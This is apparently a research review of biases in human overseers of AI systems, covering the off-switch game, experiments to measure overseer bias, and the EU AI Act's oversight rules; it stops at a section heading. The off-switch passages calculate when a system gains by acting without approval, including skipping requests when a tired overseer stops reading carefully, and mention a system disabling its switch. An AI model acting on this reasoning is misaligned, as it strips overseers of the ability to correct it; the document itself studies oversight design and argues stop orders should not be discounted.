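A bias can also make behaviour more informative. If the observer of Alice's walk knew how she discounts and that a donut is worth 6 to her, they could infer that the café is worth between 10 and 15 to her. If it were worth less than 10, she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more than 15, she would have walked past the second one. If an unbiased person had walked to the café, the observer could infer only that it was worth more than 6 to them.

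*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how well an observer could infer the rewards of simulated people with various irrationalities, such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and loss aversion. In small randomly generated problems with 64 possible reward functions, the observer could learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, at some strength of every irrationality except loss aversion. This required the observer to know the type and strength of the irrationality.

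In Chan and colleagues' driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the observer learned almost nothing about which of four reward functions they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, and the observer gained about half of the information needed to identify the reward function. These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof because the observer had only four reward functions to choose from, while the proof allows any reward function.

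An observer who wrongly assumed that an irrational person was rational apart from random slips could do worse than if it had kept its initial guess. Identifying the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength was often much better. For a system that learns from its overseer, a rough allowance for present bias is therefore probably better than none. This conclusion is tentative because Chan and colleagues studied no real people, and their encouraging result did not hold for loss aversion, one of the biases most relevant to shutdown.

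### The off-switch game

A system can also learn from an overseer's decision to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a system that serves a person would leave its off switch alone. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to design a system that would accept being switched off, but had at best produced one that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

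In the game, a system is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the system has only a probability distribution over it. The system can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide. If π(U) is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead, the system's gain from deferring is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Here E is the average over the system's beliefs. The first term is the average result of deferring, and the second is the best the system can do alone. A rational person blocks an action only when it would hurt them, so Δ is never negative with such a person, and it is positive whenever the system thinks U could be either good or bad.

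Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking gives 9 − 3 = 6 on average. Deferring to a perfect overseer, who lets only the good actions through, gives 9, so the gain from deferring, Δ, is 3. Suppose instead that the overseer catches only 13.6% of bad actions, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial, and also refuses 3% of good ones. Deferring then gives 0.9 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 30 = 6.14, so Δ is only about 0.14. If the overseer refuses 5% of good actions, Δ is about −0.04, and the system does slightly better by not deferring.

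For this action, Δ = 3h − 9f, where h is the share of bad actions that the overseer refuses and f is the share of good ones. Deferring is worthwhile only if the overseer is more than three times as likely to refuse a bad action as a good one. If the switch were pressed at random, h and f would be equal and Δ would be negative. Fatigue can also make Δ negative. If f is 3%, Δ falls from 0.24 to −0.12 as the testers' catch rate drops from 17% to 5% over a session. A system with these beliefs would then have a reason to stop asking for approval late in the session, when its overseer is no longer reading carefully.

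Much also depends on the probability the system assigns to the action being bad. The table compares a perfect overseer with the weak one, who catches 13.6% of bad actions and refuses 3% of good ones.

| Chance that the action is bad | Average value of acting | Δ with a perfect overseer | Δ with the weak overseer | Best choice with the weak overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 | 0.3 | −0.26 | Act without asking |
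| 10% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.14 | Ask |
| 25% | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.80 | Ask |
| 30% | −2.0 | 7.0 | −0.99 | Do nothing |

With the weak overseer, the system does best to ask only when the chance of a bad action is between about 7% and 27%. Below that range, the overseer's needless refusals do more harm than the rare catches do good. Above it, the overseer lets through so many bad actions that the system should not propose the action at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that a system overconfident about what people want will be hard to correct, and an underconfident one will be of little use. They also found that the loss in usefulness grows when the system has more actions to choose from.

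### Habitual approval and learned preferences

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled human error by assuming that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. In their model, a person approves an action with utility U with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/b)), where b is the amount of noise in the person's decisions. However large b is, the person never has more than a 50% chance of approving a harmful action. The testers approved far more than half of the dangerous commands, so no value of b describes them.

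*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed this restriction and showed that the system's best choice depends on only five numbers, whatever the pattern of human error: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the overseer's chance of deciding correctly in each case. In the example above, these are 0.9, 10, 30, 0.97 and 0.136. To make this choice, the system does not need to know whether an overseer approves bad actions out of fatigue, present bias or trust in the machine. It would need to know the reason to predict whether the five numbers will change by tomorrow, since sleep may cure fatigue but not present bias.

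*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) raises two objections to the 2017 analysis. The first is that the analysis represents a person who makes mistakes as someone trying to do the opposite of what they want, which is an odd description of error. The second is that its system never learns the person's preferences. In the 2025 version, the person first sends the system a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. The system estimates the person's preferences from these choices and then acts, does nothing or defers to the person.

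Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system facing a fallible person will defer only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 slightly noisy choices, a system that kept only its best estimate of those preferences never deferred. Systems that also tracked how wrong the estimate might be deferred in some cases. They conclude that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

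### What the game leaves out

The errors in the 2025 version are random, so they tend to cancel out as the system sees more choices, but a persistent bias does not. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 10 now and a harm of 15 later, for a net value of −5. An overseer with β = 0.6 counts the harm as 9 and values the action at +1. The overseer's choices teach the system that such actions are good, and the more choices it sees, the more confident it becomes and the less reason it has to ask. Asking wouldn't help anyway, because the overseer would approve the action. The off switch protects people when the system is wrong about what they want, but here the overseer makes the same mistake and so has no reason to use it.

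The game also includes only the payoffs that matter to the overseer. Suppose the overseer's company would bear 5 of the 30 units of harm and its customers the other 25. For a system that serves only the company, the weak overseer's rare catches are now worth 0.07 on average, while the needless refusals still lose 0.27. Δ is therefore −0.20, so the system should act without asking, even though asking would be better for everyone combined.

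The original game also assumes that asking has no cost. With the weak overseer, Δ was 0.14, so the benefit would disappear if an interruption cost the overseer more than 1.4% of the value of a good action. Benavoli and colleagues show that once messages have a cost, a system with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise a system for consulting them. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) covers cases where each side knows something the other does not, and includes separate costs for asking and for overseeing. In that game, a request is worthwhile only if the person steps in rather than trusting the system, and the correction is worth more than both costs combined.

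*The Oversight Game* (2025) replaces the single decision with a series of them, in which the system learns from its rewards when to ask and when to act. Its willingness to defer therefore depends on people setting those rewards correctly, rather than on uncertainty about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their game, the system's only source of information is whether the person presses the switch. If it had other sources, a system might have reason to disable the switch, gather information from them and then decide for itself.

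### Should obedience depend on competence?

All these calculations are open to a serious objection, because they let a system ignore an overseer it judges incompetent. People want an off switch in case the system is wrong, and it may be wrong about the overseer too. A system that puts the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 30% would bypass the weak overseer and lose 2.0 per action on average, twice what it would lose by deferring. A system with a detailed model of human bias would be worse in one respect, because it could explain away any order to stop as loss aversion.

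*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the game and sets three requirements. People must be able to switch the system off safely, the system must neither prevent nor provoke a shutdown, and it must work effectively the rest of the time. The requirements don't cover the competence of the person giving the instruction. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lesser value can make up for a loss of a greater one, so a designer could use them to rank obeying a shutdown order above any amount of useful work.

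The reply is that unconditional obedience can also be dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. They would also say that a system that is realistic about its own fallibility already defers more. Suppose a system estimates a 1% chance of harm but thinks there is a 20% chance that the true figure is 30%. Its overall estimate is then 6.8%, almost exactly the point at which asking the weak overseer becomes worthwhile. The objection is therefore strongest against systems that underestimate how wrong they might be, and nobody can yet guarantee that a given system doesn't.

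The law has a similar disagreement about loyalty. Under one model, a trusted agent follows the client's directions, and under another, the agent uses discretion to serve the client's best interests. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a medical AI might serve its patients' best interests while obeying the staff who operate it more strictly.

Something like this seems right for AI oversight. A system can reasonably use estimates of human attention to decide which actions to bring to an overseer, since a request that nobody reads offers no protection. But it should not use those estimates to discount an order to stop. Someone who interrupts a system unprompted is probably paying more attention than someone clicking through a hundredth request, and a pause usually does limited damage that people can later repair. The toddler is not a counterexample, because a toddler has no authority over the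 car. The people who build and regulate the car can decide in advance who has that authority, so the car does not have to judge who is competent to stop it.

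## How to test whether an overseer is biased

An overseer's employer needs to estimate how carefully the overseer checks requests, and so does a system that decides which requests to bring to them. Everyday decisions seldom provide this estimate, because a mistake can come from bad luck, missing information or a private interest as easily as from a bias. In an experiment, a researcher can separate these causes by changing one thing that should not affect an unbiased overseer's decisions, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether decisions move in the direction the bias predicts.

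| Bias | What the researcher varies | What stays the same | Result that would count against the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effect | The setting an agent starts in | The settings on offer, the effort of switching, the work | The same share of users ends up with each setting, wherever they started |
| Present bias | Whether the overseer chooses a date well ahead or on the day | The effort of the test, the risk, the information | Overseers postpone no more often on the day than when both dates are far off |
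| Loss aversion | What the system recommends, or what the researcher describes as normal | The chance of a fault and the value of every outcome | Overseers stop the system at the same chance of a fault in both versions |
| Approval fatigue | Where in the session a planted error appears | The error itself and the share of dangerous requests | Reviewers catch late errors as often as early ones |

Finding no difference counts against a bias only if the study was precise. If a study estimates a default effect of 2 percentage points with a margin of error of 12, the true effect could still be 14 points. Researchers should therefore state beforehand the smallest effect that would matter in practice, and check whether the margin of error excludes it.

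### A random starting setting

To test for the default effect, a company could start half its new users with a coding agent that asks before every command, and the other half with one that asks only when a command would reach outside its sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds both arrangements in existing products. After a month, the company would compare how many users in each group have the second setting.

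A third group that must choose a setting before starting, with neither preselected, helps show whether the default effect is a bias. Suppose 30% of users end up with the sandbox setting when the agent starts by asking, 75% when it starts with the sandbox, and 50% when they have to choose. The default effect is 45 percentage points. Roughly 20 users in 100 stayed with constant prompts although they would have picked the sandbox, and 25 in 100 stayed with the sandbox although they would have picked the prompts. If switching takes one click, the effort of switching hardly justifies either. The company could also tell a random half of each default group that a coin toss had picked their setting, which should shrink the default effect if users take the default as advice.

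A test for bias has to compare all users and all actions, including actions that never reached a prompt. In Yan's experiment on permission arrangements, people who had first written their own rules for an AI assistant approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, compared with 40.3% among people who answered every request as it came. But the rule-writers saw prompts only for actions their rules had left open, so the two percentages describe different sets of actions, and Yan does not treat the gap as an effect of writing rules. A fairer measure counts all the overreaching actions. In the initial randomised sample, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points fewer of these, with a 95% interval from 10 to 40.

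### Asking for the date twice

Three weeks before a safety review, a researcher asks an overseer whether to hold it on a particular Monday or a week later, when it will take more effort. On that Monday, the researcher asks again. The overseer knows in advance that a coin toss will decide which answer takes effect, and so has reason to take both seriously.

People also change their minds for no particular reason, so a comparison group gets the second question while both dates are still at least a week away. Suppose that 30% of overseers postpone the review when asked on the day, and 9% do so in the comparison group. Immediacy then accounts for about 21 percentage points. If both figures were 9%, the reversals would be ordinary changes of mind.

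To estimate β, the present-bias factor, the researcher varies how much worse the later date is. Suppose the review takes 10 units of effort on the Monday and 10 + x a week later. Three weeks ahead, β applies to both dates and cancels, so the overseer is indifferent when 10 = δ(10 + x₁), where x₁ is the extra effort at which they would just accept the later date. On the day, β applies only to the later date, and the overseer is indifferent when 10 = βδ(10 + x₂). Together these give

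β = (10 + x₁) / (10 + x₂).

If an overseer accepts the later date when it adds less than 0.2 units to the original 10 if asked in advance, and less than 2.5 if asked on the day, their β is 10.2/12.5, or 0.82. Real answers don't switch neatly at one value, so researchers usually estimate β together with a noise term, choosing the pair of values that makes the observed answers most likely.

This test works best in a laboratory, where the effort now and the extra effort later can both be minutes of the same dull task for the same person. In a real safety review, delay mostly harms other people. If the overseer gives that harm half its full weight, the same answers imply a β of 10.1/11.25, or 0.90, so ignoring this private incentive would make the overseer look more present-biased than they are.

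The most obvious rival explanation for a reversal is that the overseer received new information. To rule this out, the researcher can keep the case file unchanged between the two questions and ask the overseer each time how likely a fault is. Both questions should come at the same time of day to control for fatigue, and the same manager should see both answers so that accountability doesn't differ.

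The planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long work will take, can also explain delays that look like present bias. Roy-Stang and Davies propose field research on whether AI safety and governance teams finish their work by the dates they first set, and why they need extensions. Such a study would need to record when each test started as well as when it finished, because a present-biased team would put off starting, whereas a team that misjudged the work would start on time and finish late.

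Testers can also ask overseers in advance what they expect to choose on the day. A naive overseer will predict that they'll keep to the plan. Roy-Stang and Davies discuss a related error, restraint bias, in which people overestimate their self-control. They suggest testing whether people predict their own behavior more accurately after seeing data on their past restraint.

### A recommendation chosen at random

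To test for loss aversion, the researcher shows overseers cases in shuffled order, each with a stated chance of a fault between 5% and 50%. In each case, a needless stop loses V and a missed fault loses H. A coin toss determines whether the system recommends continuing or stopping, and the researcher tells the overseers that the recommendation is random. The researcher then measures the chance of a fault at which overseers begin to stop the system.

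The thresholds from the previous discussion of loss aversion become simpler when we write them as odds, the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault. After a recommendation to continue, a loss-averse overseer stops when the odds exceed λV/H. After a recommendation to stop, they do so when the odds exceed V/(λH). Dividing one by the other gives λ², and so

λ = √(odds after "continue" / odds after "stop").

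Suppose overseers stop the system at risks above 28% after a recommendation to continue and above 14% after a recommendation to stop. The odds are 0.389 and 0.163, their ratio is 2.39, and λ is the square root of that ratio, 1.55. V and H cancel in the ratio, so this estimate remains valid even if the overseers' company bears only part of the harm, though the estimate of β may then be wrong.

The test can still mistake advice-following for loss aversion, because overseers may treat the recommendation as evidence even after the researcher has told them that it is random. Suppose an overseer without loss aversion divides the odds of a fault by 1.55 when the recommendation is to continue, and multiplies them by 1.55 when it is to stop. This overseer has exactly the same two thresholds, and the formula would wrongly give a λ of 1.55. The researcher should therefore ask for the overseer's own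 estimate of the chance of a fault after the recommendation appears. If the estimate changes with the recommendation, the overseer is following advice. Loss aversion is a better explanation if only the threshold changes.

Paperwork or the fear of having to justify oneself can also raise the threshold for departing from a recommendation. In the earlier example, a fixed penalty of 0.5 for every departure raised the threshold from 20% to 30%. Multiplying V and H by ten would reduce that threshold to 21%, because the penalty would be small relative to the stakes, whereas the effect of loss aversion would not shrink. Hiding the overseer's identity from their managers in a random half of cases would test for fear of blame more directly.

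A second version of the experiment leaves out the recommendation. Half of the overseers read that an assistant is running and decide whether to switch it off. The other half read that it is off and decide whether to switch it back on. The risks and outcomes are the same for both groups. Both groups should have to sign for either choice, because otherwise omission bias could explain the result.

Roy-Stang and Davies propose describing the same AI safety measure to some people as giving a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and to others as giving a one-in-three chance that nobody will die. They cite an experiment in which 72% of people chose a treatment when it was described by the lives it would save, and 22% chose it when it was described by the deaths it would allow. Their test would show whether wording sways decisions about AI, but it could not measure the loss-aversion coefficient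 λ, because neither version mixes gains with losses.

### Planted errors and sample size

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes habituation testing, in which reviewers see proposals that are harmless but materially wrong, and the system stops any they approve from taking effect. The test is meant to show how autonomous an agent really is, since an agent whose approvals are a formality has more freedom than its official classification suggests. The paper also recommends recording approval times and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. These data are easier to collect but harder to interpret.

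To test for approval fatigue, the researcher should plant errors at random positions in the session, which Anthropic may not have done in its trial of 1,053 testers. The researcher should also include safe requests that look odd, to measure how often reviewers refuse harmless requests, and give a random half of the reviewers a break. If reviewers catch fewer errors as the session goes on but improve after the break, fatigue is a more likely cause than a learned expectation that danger is rare.

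*Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a person auditing an AI system may see data that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to sustain attention. It asks for ways to measure and reduce the resulting biases. One way to measure them is to give groups of reviewers different shares of dangerous requests while keeping the planted error in the same position.

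How many reviewers would a trial need? Let p₁ and p₂ be the catch rates in the two groups. The number of people in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Suppose a company hopes a new approval screen will raise the catch rate from 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's trial, to 20%. The sum in brackets is 0.1175 + 0.1600 = 0.2775, and the squared difference is 0.064² = 0.0041, so n is about 530 per group, or 1,060 people in all. The table applies the formula to other comparisons from earlier sections.

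| Comparison | Rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| New screen, as hoped | 13.6% and 20% | 530 |
| New screen, half the improvement | 13.6% and 16.8% | 1,970 |
| Early and late planted errors | 17% and 5% | 100 |
| Default effect with a five-minute switch | 68.75% and 81.25% | 185 |

These figures assume that each person contributes one result. Planting several errors per person reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's results tend to be similar. If r is the correlation between one person's results, planting m errors per person reduces the number of people from n to n[1 + (m − 1)r]/m. With ten errors each and an r of 0.3, the trial of the new screen needs about 200 people per group instead of 530. But each person would have to answer 500 requests to keep planted errors at one in 50. Putting the ten errors into 100 requests would make them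 five times as common and probably make the reviewers more alert.

Small studies can detect only large effects. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's actions, using one of four approval screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts, one in time order and the other organised by their combined consequences. Comparing them is a useful way to separate the effect of presentation from that of information. But with 20 people per screen and a correlation of 0.3 between each person's decisions, the study could reliably detect only a gap about as large as that between 50% and 75%, even if all 12 decisions bore on the same question.

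Testing an individual overseer is harder still. If a reviewer catches 3 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 5% to 36%, so an employer could not conclude that the reviewer is better or worse than the testers in Anthropic's trial.

### When the AI is right three times out of four

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants judged the answers of an AI model that they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

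The first experiment used 192 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants gave a probability for their preferred answer, questioned a language model, then revised their probability. The model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when asked them directly beforehand. A random half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

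The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, less than the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's original answer. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall. It did help when the model was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. A £6 bonus offer, which half of the participants knew about, had no detectable effect.

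Each of the 192 participants answered one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 got it right. In 20 of those 72 cases, though, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so there may have been no error to catch. Researchers who plant errors can avoid this problem by showing reviewers text that doesn't change.

The second experiment did so with 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They gave a probability before seeing the model's answer, again after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of the participants also received research suggestions written by the model. A simulation had suggested that a sample of 106 would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions out of 48. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them.

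Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, suggesting that participants who found support for any part of a wrong answer became surer of its conclusion. This is plausible but not certain, because an unbiased person who checks five claims in a wrong answer and finds four of them true should also become somewhat more confident. Participants could tell good answers from bad to some extent, since they moved further towards the model's answer when it was right.

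A cleaner test would randomly assign people to do their research before or after seeing the model's answer. If research alone leads people to the same wrong answers with the same confidence, the evidence misled them. If only the people who saw the model's answer first become more confident in it, confirmation bias is the better explanation. Ten people in the study worked without the model and averaged 73% accuracy, but they were not a randomised group, and the margin of error around their average is about 9 points.

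In its questions on systematic human error, UK AISI asks whether developers could improve a model's training by giving more weight to the judgements that human raters are more confident in. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest caution, because their participants became more confident in wrong answers, and this method would give those judgements more weight too. UK AISI also asks whether giving raters more time helps or hurts. It says that raters should ideally spend little time on both very easy and very hard choices, so a researcher could test whether they spend the most time on the choices in between. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask more broadly what people's ratings of AI outputs measure, since an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer. A researcher could easily test for this by adding a clearly bad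 answer to a pair and checking whether the ranking of the original two changes.

### Hiring and lending with an AI adviser

UK AISI also asks whether people tend to rely on an AI assistant too little or too much, given its accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, found that participants mostly ignored the AI. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, each of whom made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

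The applicants were 528 members of the public who, months earlier, had each added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers paid each professional according to what one of the applicants they had chosen had done, about 6 euros on average in hiring and 4.40 in banking. They then assigned the professionals at random to three groups.

| Group | People | Advice |
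|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | None |
| "Fair" AI | 474 | Grades that ignored gender and nationality |
| "Generic" AI | 477 | Grades that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat |

The professionals knew which kind of AI they had, and the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate, but they were no less likely to follow it than the fair one. Without an AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI but became a preference for men with the generic AI, under which Italians also did worse. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

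The AI's influence was nevertheless weak. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for someone who ignored the grades. The Commission's two accounts can therefore sound contradictory, though both are correct. According to EU Policy Lab (2024), overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

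Whether the professionals made a mistake depends on the goal they are judged against. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, so if their aim was to make money, they relied on it too little. But the researchers did not test the AI on applicants outside its training data, and they concede it may do less well on new ones. If the professionals' aim was to treat people equally, following the generic AI was a mistake even when it earned them more.

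Private incentives are a serious alternative explanation, because the payment rewarded picking productive applicants, not fairness. In interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. Paying a randomly assigned third group a flat fee, or rewarding some participants for equal treatment, would show how much of the discrimination came from the payment.

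### Paid testers and real overseers

The Commission study is more convincing than a study of students because its participants make similar decisions for a living. Even so, they criticised its choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the recommendations, and complained that they never learned whether the AI's decisions, or their own, had turned out well.

Testing paid outsiders raises more doubts. Recchia and colleagues let their freelancers use substitutes, and at least one did. But paid outsiders may sometimes resemble future overseers. UK AISI expects that auditors of AI systems that do research will often be unfamiliar with the code they review.

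The best way to settle the question is to give both groups the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) does this with people from the United States Military Academy and the general public. Participants identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, receive advice from what they are told is either an AI or a human analyst, and decide again. The adviser's confidence and accuracy vary. An AI company could do the same with its release staff and a sample of paid testers. If the two groups showed a similar default effect or λ, researchers could run the larger trials on testers alone.

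Small stakes are hard to avoid in experiments. The professionals in the Commission study earned a few euros each. Recchia and colleagues offered some of their freelancers $15 for each correct answer, which could add up to several hundred dollars, but a shutdown can involve millions. Higher stakes could reduce fatigue, because people check more carefully when a mistake matters, but they could also increase loss aversion, which has tended to be stronger in experiments with larger sums. A laboratory estimate may therefore be too high for some biases and too low for others.

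People who know they are being tested may also behave unusually well. A company that plants errors in real work can tell reviewers that tests will happen without saying when. Refusing should be the right response to both planted and real errors, so that a reviewer who suspects a test has no reason to approve the request. The planted errors must look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart.

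### Decisions too rare for a trial

A reviewer of coding requests can make hundreds of decisions in a week, but a company might make only a dozen release decisions in a year. At that rate, collecting the 1,060 decisions in the sample-size example would take 88 years. Detecting even a huge difference, such as teams withdrawing a system in 30% of cases under one description and 60% under another, would take about 80 decisions, or nearly seven years. By then, the staff, the models and the rules would all have changed. A responsible company also wouldn't randomize what it tells its release committee about a real danger.

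Researchers can study rare decisions indirectly, in three ways.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, in which a real team works through an invented release | Includes meetings, deadlines and disagreement | Few teams take part, and nobody bears the consequences | Fear of blame, group decisions |
| Vignettes, short written cases that professionals judge | Each person can judge dozens of cases that differ in one fact | People may not do what they say they would | Loss aversion, sunk costs |
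| Records of past decisions | Real overseers and real stakes | Nobody randomised anything, and reasons may be missing | Present bias |

Vignettes are a poor way to study present bias, because people who only imagine running a test tonight don't have to put in the effort. They suit the sunk-cost effect much better. A researcher could send 200 safety managers the same description of a faulty system, but tell half that it had cost 2 million dollars and half that it had cost 200 million. The description would have to state the chance of a fault and the cost of replacing the system, so that the two groups differ only in what they are told about past spending.

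Simulations can also test the beliefs behind a decision. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest a game in which people work with an AI that follows their instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, and then rate their control over it from 0 to 10. Overseers who overestimate their control would underestimate the harm of leaving a system running, because they would expect to correct it later. The scale is a weak point, since a rating of 9 does not necessarily mean 90%. Researchers could instead ask people how many of their next 20 instructions the AI will follow, and then check the answer. Roy-Stang and Davies also raise the deeper problem that an AI might follow instructions strategically to gain trust.

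Only records show real overseers deciding under real pressure, but they are often records of failures. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues collected. These reports help to show how approvals go wrong, but not how often, because nobody reports an approval that went well. A researcher looking for a bias also needs the decisions that turned out well.

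Companies could make their records much more useful by noting, at the time, each safety test's planned date, every change to that date, and the estimated effort and risk on each occasion. Roy-Stang and Davies recommend recording the predictions and reasons behind decisions to protect against hindsight bias, the feeling afterwards that the outcome was obvious. The same record would let an outsider see whether a postponement followed new information. If teams repeatedly postponed tests in the final days before they were due, while their estimates of effort and risk stayed the same, that pattern would be the closest thing to the two-question experiment that real release decisions allow.

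## Remedies: awareness, redesign and replacing the reviewer

A company that finds its overseers missing dangers can warn them about bias, change what they see and how often, or give the decision to a machine. A warning mostly changes how much suspicion an overseer needs before refusing. A better-designed request can make a danger easier to see, and with fewer requests, the overseer can give each one more attention. A machine reviewer doesn't tire, but it makes mistakes of its own. Warnings, the remedy named in European law, have the least evidence behind them.

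### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to supply them in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

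None of this applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments published in July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and credit scoring. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. The amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for some of those products where other laws protect people at least as well. Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. Most approvals of a coding agent's commands probably fall outside Article 14, because coding in itself is not a high-risk use.

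Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty in Article 14 should fall on the deployer instead of the provider, or at least on both. The provider controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls the overseers' workload, training and accountability, and psychologists have linked all three to automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to appoint competent, trained overseers, but it doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together as binding deployers too.

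Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system that comes with a clear warning about automation bias, then gives each reviewer 200 applications a day. The provider can say it warned the bank, and the bank has broken no explicit rule about the bias, but the reviewers have little time to do anything except agree with the system.

Proving a breach would be hard, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision is rarely enough to show that automation bias caused it. Experts may also disagree about what the right decision was. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a provider of hiring software promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The software picks four of ten men and three of ten women, a ratio of 75%. An overseer who accepts this result may have deferred to the software, or may have judged that a difference of one person is no sign of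 unfairness. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could, for instance, check how quickly an overseer made each decision.

They propose that the technical standards now being written for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written when the Act was still a proposal, went further. It called for randomised trials of human oversight as part of the approval of every high-risk system, and for keeping a system off the market in its current form if overseers could not prevent its biases. Regulators would then assess how many errors overseers catch, which they can measure, instead of what overseers know. Such trials would be expensive, since detecting even a moderate improvement can take a thousand participants.

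### What a warning changes

The few relevant studies give little reason to rely on a warning alone. The Commission's experiment warned some hiring and lending professionals that following their AI adviser might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as others followed a fair one. The Parliament Magazine article reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm's advice, even after they were told how it worked and had used it for several rounds. Expertise doesn't seem to be enough either. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a report by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

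Showing people failures looks more promising than telling them about a bias. The EDPS cites research in which directly exposing people to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. This fits the earlier finding that people who had just seen an agent visibly fail caught more of its hidden defects, although a single correct task seemed to undo most of the benefit. Such training may therefore need to be repeated often.

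A warning can also make people too suspicious, which Laux and Ruschemeier call overcorrection. The illustrative reviewer from the discussion of approval fatigue refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones. If a warning lowers this reviewer's criterion from 1.5 to 1.0 but leaves their sensitivity at 0.78, they will refuse 27% of dangerous commands and 8% of harmless ones. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer makes about 385 additional needless refusals for each additional dangerous command they catch. The warning then does more good than harm only if missing a dangerous command is more than about 385 times as harmful as a needless refusal.

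Awareness has a clearer use against present bias, because only people who expect to procrastinate have a reason to set up a commitment device.

### Sending the reviewer fewer requests

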